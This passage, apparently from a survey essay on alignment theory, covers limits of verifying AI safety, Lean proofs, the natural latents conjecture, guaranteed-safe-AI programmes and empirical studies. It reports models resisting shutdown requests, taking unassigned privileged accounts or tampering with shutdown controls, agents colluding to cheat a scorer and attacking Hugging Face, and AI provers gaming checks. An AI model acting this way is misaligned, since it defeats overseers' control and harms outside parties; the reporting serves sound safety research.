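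Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its alignment decidable. Consider a controller that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs a forbidden command if T has finished by then. The controller halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them exactly when T never halts. Exhaustive testing therefore also needs a limit on the size of the input, which the neural network example has. Replacing rejected outputs works without that limit, but it requires a judge that can recognise harm from a single output. It also requires a safe alternative in every situation, such as waiting, which is usually possible for the cart but not for an aircraft in flight.

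Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the restriction to finite machines helps with only one machine at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which properties hold in all finite structures. For example, a controller might run T for as long as its memory allows and go down the stairs if T halts. This controller is safe on computers of every size exactly when T never halts. The objection is correct, but a developer who knows which computer the agent will use doesn't need a guarantee for all sizes.

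Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this doesn't follow. A cart might rewrite its route planner every night and still be unable to alter the circuit that keeps it off the stairs. A single proof about that circuit would cover every version of the cart.

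### Finite machines and infeasible checks

A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input and runs for longer than 2ᵐ steps, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. A tester who watches it for 2ᵐ steps can therefore determine whether it ever does harm. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, and a supercomputer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about two weeks to run that many. But 100 bytes of memory allow 2⁸⁰⁰ states, which is more than 10²⁴⁰.

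Pérez-Acle proves that no tester can always decide whether a program does harm within T steps much faster than by running the program. An adversary can write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code, does harm if the tester answers "safe", and otherwise does nothing. If the tester answers well before step T, its answer is wrong. An always-correct tester must therefore run for roughly T steps on this program, even if the program's code is very short. When T = 2ᵐ, the time needed grows exponentially with the memory m. The tester also needs about as much memory as the programs it tests.

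Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar bound for systems that may answer "don't know". An accurate system must give that answer about one such program unless it runs for almost T steps. But Nayebi shows that a randomised procedure can check an agent's safety over a limited horizon in polynomial time.

A neural network usually processes a single input quickly, but it may have too many possible inputs to check. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its variables. For example, a cart with 60 on-off sensors might go down the stairs only when their readings make the formula false. One such combination shows that the cart is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out all of the roughly 10¹⁸ combinations. No known method is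 always much faster than trying them all, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects other results of this kind. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, and EXPSPACE-complete for an idealised class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The transformer result rules out a fast general method unconditionally, while the ReLU result does so only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven.

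Großmann argues from these results that alignment is not solvable in general, but he acknowledges that they describe the worst case and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. Developers can consider ease of verification when they choose a design.

Developers can also accept less than perfect safety. If a cart passes 300 tests on randomly chosen sensor readings, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of such readings. The hardness result in *The Alignment Trap* doesn't apply to a margin this large. But the tests would almost certainly miss a cart that goes down the stairs on only one in 10¹⁸ combinations of readings, and someone who knew that combination could trigger the fall at will.

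## Machine-checked proofs and the gap between a proof and the physical world

Although no test can classify every program, a developer can prove properties of a particular design. Language models now write many such proofs and computers check them, which makes mistakes in the reasoning easier to catch. It is still hard to ensure that a theorem means what its users think, and that the real machine behaves like the one in the theorem.

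### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, for example, the user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. This holds whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and even if nobody understands it.

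Some shortcuts bypass the kernel, such as Lean's option to settle a calculation by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a flaw in a compiled function made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem, whose genuine formalisation, by Anthropic, takes 13 million lines. The function extracts a piece of a text. By its definition in Lean's logic, a one-byte piece from an extremely distant position is empty, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A user could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

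The kernel itself was sound. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and in this case the list included an extra axiom that the compiled code could be trusted. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

A mistake in the statement is harder to catch, because Lean cannot check whether the statement matches what the author meant. Suppose an engineer represents the delivery cart's position as a number from 0 to 3 and proves that the position never becomes 4. The theorem is true of all 6,561 policies, including the one that always drives right, because the model has no square 4. Lean would accept the proof even though a real cart that always drove right would go down the stairs.

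Careful labelling helps readers see what a formal proof leaves out. Reservoir's *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results from the literature. Its maintainers mark 19 as proving less than the results they are named after, and note what each one omits.

### The natural latents conjecture

In 2026, Lean checked a proof of a conjecture that several researchers had failed to prove by hand. The conjecture comes from work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice is guaranteed to be able to express her latent in terms of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, only if hers is "natural".

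For example, let X be whether a bathroom mirror is foggy, Y whether the person in front of it has goose pimples, and Λ the temperature of the room. Λ is approximately natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the temperature, looking at the mirror adds almost nothing to what they know about the skin.
- Redundancy: for someone who has seen either the mirror or the skin, looking at the other adds almost nothing to what they know about the temperature.

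This works only if the mirror clears at about the same temperature at which goose pimples appear. Someone who has seen both is still partly uncertain about the exact temperature. A coarser summary, "warm" or "cold", leaves out that uncertainty, and an observer can tell which applies from either the mirror or the skin.

The conjecture is that if two observables share an approximate summary with randomness in it, they also share a deterministic one, with a bounded increase in error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that deterministic summaries are nearly unique. This makes them useful, because two agents who each find one have found almost the same summary.

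To state the conjecture exactly, let I(A; B | C) be the number of bits that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C, and let H(A | C) be the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows C. The total error of the random summary Λ is

I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X),

and the total error of a deterministic summary Γ is

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y).

The conjecture is that there is a single constant C such that every pair of observables X and Y with finitely many values has some Γ whose error is at most C times the error of any Λ. This is easy to show when Λ has no error. For instance, if Λ consists of a label that X and Y share and an unrelated coin toss, dropping the toss gives Γ.

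### A proof that failed and a proof that nobody had read

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own, with a constant of 9, four months later in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof first replaced Λ with a new variable, sampled using only one observable, so that one of the redundancy conditions held exactly. By an earlier theorem of theirs, this resampling increases the other errors by at most a small factor.

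That theorem was wrong. Its proof repeatedly shrank the difference between two probability distributions and dropped terms that should have become negligible, but the procedure also shrank the probabilities themselves. Suppose an event has probability 0.04 in one distribution and 0.01 in the other, so the square roots are 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing both probabilities by 100 reduces the difference between the square roots from 0.1 to 0.01, but that is still half of the larger root, so the dropped terms matter as much as before.

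Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw after working through the argument for about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error could grow without limit. Lorell then proved in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) that resampling works for a different measure of error, but the original conjecture remained open.

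Gillen and Harwood also searched numerically for the worst case. For observables with two possible values each, the best deterministic summary never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best random one. They found no convincing examples of a higher ratio for observables with three values. They suggested that an automated prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a Lean proof with a constant of 1771, after about a month of experiments with language models. He had not studied the proof's internals carefully, so other people's confidence in it depended on Lean's check and on whether the formal statement matched the conjecture. Another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture independently and without AI, and a small amount of connecting code derived that version from Lorell's files. This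 researcher had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their task easier, so he or she also ran the proof through a checker that is harder to cheat than Lean's usual one.

With more help from language models, Lorell and others lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. A language model reviewed the proof of 698 and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. The model also found that the main theorems in the published files still gave 1771 instead of the headline figure of 698.

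Lowering the constant from 1771 to 96 makes the theorem much more useful. If a random summary has an error of 0.001 bits, a constant of 1771 guarantees only that some deterministic summary has an error of at most 1.77 bits. That guarantee is useless for two yes-or-no observables, because a summary that never changes already has an error of at most 1 bit. With a constant of 96, the guaranteed maximum falls to 0.096 bits. One researcher also found that the constant must be at least 1.948, so the numerical search had missed the worst cases.

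The first proof did not explain why the conjecture is true. Lorell was asked why the problem had no common-sense proof. He said he had no idea, and hoped a simpler proof would provide some insight. Another participant expected insight only from a proof with a nearly optimal constant, since a loose bound can come from steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem.

Someone who hasn't understood the proof can easily misjudge how far the result extends. One researcher wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic summary also has to be at least as good at mediation as the random one. A language model showed that this version is false. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Let Λ reveal X 1 percent of the time and otherwise be blank. These are the errors in bits:

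| Summary | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ (random) | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| Γ that never changes | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Γ that copies X | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The stronger version rules out the constant summary because its mediation error is slightly too high. Every other deterministic summary has a redundancy error of at least 0.469, which is 100 times the error of Λ. Making Λ blank more often raises that ratio without limit. The proved theorem still holds because it compares only the totals.

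### World model, specification and verifier

The natural latents theorem is about probability distributions, so it can be verified without checking a physical object. A proof that a real cart is safe also depends on how floors, wheels and people behave. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that AI systems should have to prove that critical actions are safe before carrying them out. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* describes how this might stop a terrorist attack with an engineered virus. Neither the DNA synthesis machines nor the drones meant to spread the virus would run without a safety check.

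Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a general framework for such proposals. Omohundro is one of the authors, as is Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the subject. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and includes uncertainty.
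- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

For the cart, the world model might cap the chance of a skid on a wet floor at 3 percent. The specification might require the chance of a fall on any given day to be below one in a million. The verifier would then calculate whether the cart's controller meets that limit in every case the model allows. This check does not depend on how the developers trained the controller or whether anyone can interpret it. In this respect the framework is as general as the theorems about all agents of a kind, although each certificate covers only one system.

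People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do instead of trying to predict what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in each case. For example, if a cart is safe whichever way a pedestrian steps, the model doesn't need to predict the pedestrian's movements. The drawback is that the longer the list, the more likely the verifier is to reject every controller that does any useful work.

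"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Higher up are models fully audited by human experts and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The paper also ranks specifications, from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete description of everything people might want in any situation.

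The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.9 percent for a thousand steps but only about 37 percent for a million. Yudkowsky had favoured proofs because they avoid this kind of accumulating risk, but errors in the world model reintroduce it. A single wrong estimate of how slippery the floor is can also invalidate the whole guarantee.

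### Rules for agent software

Specifications are easiest to write for software, where the designers choose the possible states. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes systems in which one AI agent receives a request and divides it among other agents and tools. In the paper's example, a user asks a financial planner to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third makes the investment through a bank's software.

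They give 30 properties, 16 for the coordinating agent and 14 for the life of a single task, in temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic. Two of them, slightly simplified, are:

- AG(request → AF response)
- AG(invoke(e) → validated(e))

AG means "at every moment in every possible course of events", and AF means "now or later in every possible course of events". The first formula requires that every request eventually gets a response. The second requires the coordinating agent to call another agent or tool e only if e has passed the system's validation process.

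A program can check such formulas on a finite model by searching all the model's states. But Allegrini and colleagues built their models from the published rules for how agents communicate, and left deriving models from code to future work. A proof would therefore apply to a product only if the product's code behaved like the model. The two formulas also permit much harm. For example, a planner satisfies both if it sends the user's savings to a thief through a validated banking tool and then reports that it has finished.

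### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to make such proofs practical by funding the *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 framework. ARIA's page for the programme gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

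Dalrymple had planned to pay a team to train AI models specially for this work, but ARIA later cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director.

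In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware. It is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, funding for cybersecurity projects is still open, while several theory projects have closed.

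There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. However, the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI can change this.

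For physical systems controlled by neural networks, the plan relies on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. A simple certificate for the cart numbers each square by its distance from the charger. If every move from squares 1, 2 and 3 lowers the number, the cart must reach the charger within three moves. A checker only has to examine one move from each square and can ignore how the controller chose it. For a power grid, an AI system would have to find the numbers, but the checker could stay small and simple.

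Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the tools in training too, because a trusted kernel accepts only proofs that cover all cases, which makes it harder to cheat than a set of tests. This is true of the kernel, but the flaw that Trail of Bits found in Lean suggests that a model rewarded for passing a checker might learn to exploit the software around the kernel.

Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. An outsider also needs some reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them, since a proof about the cart's controller is no use if someone has installed a different program.

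### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 to formal verification as a route to AI safety, arguing that there is no adequate model of the physical world for the proofs to use. He said that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. There is also no formal definition of harm, so it is unclear what a proof that an AI system will not harm people would have to show.

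Omohundro replied that the laws of physics for everyday conditions are known. The Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity cover everything outside extreme settings such as black holes and the early universe. Engineers also have their own formal models and safety rules, some of which researchers are translating into Lean. He answered objections based on undecidability by pointing out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, a forecast that has held up well.

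Other participants in the discussion doubted that knowing the fundamental laws helps much. Nobody has derived in detail how water freezes from particle physics alone. Scientists instead combine problem-specific approximations with measurements of real water. Unlimited computing power might make the measurements unnecessary, but a verifier has to run on an actual computer. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics is not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't determine.

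A supporter of formal verification also objected that it is much easier to protect a program from the world than the world from a program. An engineer can prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, the engineer would need a description of every system the program might contact, including flaws that nobody has found. Proving that a piece of DNA poses no threat to human biology would be harder still.

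Omohundro answered that his focus is on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. Under his plan, untrusted AI systems would design software and hardware and supply proofs that the designs meet given goals, and trusted systems would check the proofs. This avoids much of Dickson's objection because it does not require a proof that the AI itself will behave well, but it also gives up much of what people hope for from provably safe AI. One critic noted that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this was a potentially huge problem.

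The 2024 framework that Ammann helped to write contains three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for known uncertainties, such as how slippery a floor is, but much less well for mechanisms nobody has thought of.

Another reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem. For example, a self-driving car's million safe miles are evidence about the future only if other drivers keep behaving the same way around it. But this reply doesn't show that explicit assumptions will be accurate enough for a useful guarantee.

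The third reply is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree with Dickson about the difficulty of ruling out harm. A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since the effects of advice depend on many facts about the recipient. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. They suggest using more easily defined substitutes for harm where possible, such as a limit on how dangerous a newly designed molecule can be.

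Ammann proposes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. Someone still has to define which outcomes are harmful, and she treats this partly as a political question of how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. Her unresolved questions also include how far the programme's methods can extend beyond cybersecurity and whether frontier models will remain steerable enough through 2030 to help with the work.

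## How well the theorems predict real AI systems

The most capable agents today are language models that use tools, and many of the theorems don't apply to them. A language model doesn't need a proof before it acts, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent it from building a successor. The theorems about AIXI assume unlimited computing power, which language models don't have. The world-model theorems require a low failure rate on every test goal, which even small agents with explicit models didn't achieve. Undecidability applies to language models, as to all programs, but it doesn't determine whether a particular model is safe.

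The theorems about expected utility, power-seeking and shutdown assume less about an agent's inner workings. They mainly assume that it has consistent preferences and acts on them, which researchers can test by observing its behavior.

### Consistency of preferences

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between two items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings.

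A model with a single ranking can still give inconsistent answers if random noise sometimes changes its choices. If it ranks A above B and B above C, and picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because A and C are furthest apart. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this standard. In nearly every case, the shortfall was larger than any single ranking with independent noise could plausibly produce, and it remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

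The expected utility theorem and Thornley's first shutdown theorem both assume transitive preferences, so they don't cover a model whose overall pattern of choices is intransitive. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several consistent rankings and uses one at random for each choice. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about cities, the most heavily weighted ranking put Denver 41st out of 50, while two others put it third. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons at once could produce a similar pattern.

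A model of this kind could lose money even if each of its rankings were consistent. Suppose it draws a new ranking for every decision, preferring A to B 60 percent of the time and B to A otherwise. A trader repeatedly offers to swap the item the model holds for the other one, charging $1 per swap. If the model accepts whenever its current ranking favours the swap, the trader collects about $48 from 100 offers. This would matter when a model changes rankings in the middle of a longer task, which the experiment didn't test.

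More capable models may have more consistent preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had preference cycles less often (a correlation of −0.67). Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend in 2025 by asking models which of two outcomes they preferred, though the models' answers had no consequences.

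Part of the trend arises because some models tended to choose an option for its position in the prompt, which also creates cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For a second set of tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, the correlation among the 13 less biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider a model with cycles incoherent, whatever causes the cycles.

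The trend gives some support to the claim that capable agents come to resemble utility maximisers. It doesn't show that the threat of exploitation causes this, and it reveals little about what a consistent model will prefer. The models in this study avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the asker. They also preferred abstract, reflective questions to almost everything real people had asked, but neither preference implies anything about seeking power.

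Both experiments forced the models to choose, so neither could detect a preferential gap like the one between the wedding album and the Fabergé egg. To find one, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices changed. These experiments therefore did not test the axiom of completeness.

### Responses to shutdown requests

Thornley also co-wrote *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how models respond when someone asks them to stop. It inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents working on software and recorded what a model did next. It tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Refusing,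 postponing and carrying on with the task all counted as failures to comply.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted a false request in a file or query result that the agent had to read, so that stopping was the mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

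| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

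The higher failure rates without a signature check loosely fit the off-switch game, because a request of unknown origin is weaker evidence of what an informed human wants. But in 77 percent of these failures, with the two benchmarks combined, the model carried on without formally refusing or postponing. It may have doubted the request or given it little attention. Doubt also can't explain the 61 percent of failures in sessions with real developers that came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In those sessions, the models often said that the task came first.

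These figures provide little evidence about Thornley's first theorem, which predicts whether an agent will influence the chance that someone presses the button, because the tests begin after the shutdown request has arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, and an agent might resist more when pursuing a goal it acquired in training. The results test more directly the first of Soares and colleagues' five conditions, that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and no model met this condition in every test.

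The figures are harder to reconcile with Krakovna and Kramar's argument about trained agents. By Thorstad's account, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. As in Turner and colleagues' proof, swapping the rewards of those two states turns any reward function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on, if the agent is patient enough. Both functions fit the training equally well, so the agent has at most an even chance of accepting shutdown, and each additional state of this kind lowers that chance.

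Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that trained models generalise in a similar way to people. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't be tempted by an unattended albino snake just because it is new. Compliance rates above 96 percent support him only if the requests were unlike anything in the models' training. Developers have good reason to train models to stop on request, and if they did, the tests don't cover the new situations the argument is about.

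### Shortcuts and power

The power-seeking theorems concern most possible goals, but developers can also test whether agents with ordinary goals seek extra resources or resist shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to submit a job before a deadline and could use a more privileged account that nobody had assigned to it. In another, it could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

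The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these, and 85 percent occurred in three of the seven tasks. Blocking the official procedure had the biggest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 of the 210 runs in that condition. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The overall rate is a little hard to interpret because two of the eight conditions permitted the shortcut.

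Some models break rules when they can't otherwise finish a task. This supports the informal idea behind the power-seeking argument, that an agent will sometimes seek resources or continued operation as a means to another goal. It neither confirms nor contradicts Turner and colleagues' theorem, which only counts reward functions. Reading the theorem as a forecast that most agents would grab resources at the first opportunity would have led to a wrong prediction about these models.

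### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

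Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate closed environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared infrastructure and credentials. The agents already had a way to cheat, but they were interested in the scorer partly because they wrongly believed it would fail them if the cheating was obvious.

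The incident closely resembles Everitt and colleagues' example of a chess program that might tamper with the software that reports who won. It also fits Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent rewarded through a signal will try to control the signal. It doesn't confirm their theorem, because nobody knows whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake or had merely learned to pursue one. The agents' attempts to get credentials are a clear example of seeking power for a narrow purpose.

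Some agents, though, deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the group. This contradicts the simple prediction that agents will try to keep themselves running, but it is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem, which covers only most reward functions. An agent that cares about the group's success may gain by ending its own run. The agents also cooperated on a large scale without proving anything about each other's code, so the results about FairBot neither explain nor contradict this cooperation.

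### Mathematics without experiments

Most of this evidence comes from people who study existing models. Many researchers in agent foundations, the theory of agents, do no experiments. Altair argues that the field aims to explain something in the real world, as science does, but uses almost entirely mathematical methods. He finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test, and he thinks existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to explain. He believes researchers already have the facts they need about agents and lack only an understanding of them.

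In the longest reply, an anonymous critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complex system, many similar ones don't, and that only experiments can tell them apart. In the critic's view, people remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study humans and current AI models as agents, and that if a theory makes no useful predictions about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems, which may be just as messy.

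Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes physics at scales no experiment can reach. In his view, the field studies idealised superintelligent systems and makes no testable predictions about present ones. Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, and that it should eventually make such predictions. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, but after more than three years he has no theory ready to test.

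Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, expected language models to be fairly good at predicting data generated by random programs without special training, because he thinks they approximate the kind of ideal prediction that AIXI uses. He was apparently right, though he called the evidence loose, and it concerns prediction rather than safety. Still, it shows that theory about ideal agents can suggest experiments on real models.

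Defenders of the purely mathematical approach often cite Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters corrected him, saying that as far as they knew, Turing was trying to solve a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert in his 1936 paper, and his practical work came later. Altair agreed that he wasn't sure of the history. The correction weakens the analogy a little, since Turing wasn't trying to solve an engineering problem in advance, but his theory still came before the machines and applied to them.

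A bigger difficulty is that computation may have been unusually easy to define. Any program that runs on a real computer fits Turing's definition, so his results apply to it with little further checking. There is no equivalent definition of an agent. One commenter suggested that agents might turn out to be more like the systems studied in complexity science, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to learn much of the behaviour by simulation and observation. For example, Chawla and colleagues found that a certain model's preferences are intransitive, which mathematics alone could not have shown. Until someone checks a model's preferences, nobody knows whether the theorems about transitive agents apply to it.

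This argument dates back to at least 2017, when Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, doubted that MIRI's theoretical work would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He also noted that the work had few strong advocates among AI researchers.

### Resolution

The largest current attempt to connect theory with practice is Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 and originally called Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has granted it $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

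Resolution would like a proof that a superintelligent system is safe before anyone builds it, but expects to settle for much less. One aim is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms. Resolution intends to prove its guarantees under assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

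One of the methods Resolution hopes to analyse is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. A proof that the best debate strategies are safe would be useless if training never led the systems to those strategies. Resolution therefore wants specialists in game theory and machine learning to work on the problem together.

It also calls for AI models to do much of the research. Models can produce far more ideas than people can examine, so proofs have another use: a failed proof attempt is a reason to discard an idea. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed methods work, and that experiments wrongly approve 5 percent of the others. About 50 bad methods then survive alongside the 10 good ones. If researchers also require a proof, and this second check independently passes 5 percent of the bad methods, only two or three of them remain. In practice the two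 checks won't be fully independent, since a method may pass both a small experiment and a simplified proof and still fail in a large system.

Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but also that their own theories and proofs will be "toy", so another experiment could always add confidence. They see judgement as the main obstacle to automating research. The language models that helped prove the natural latents conjecture had a precise statement to work on, and the founders think choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They are not confident that automated research will work in time.

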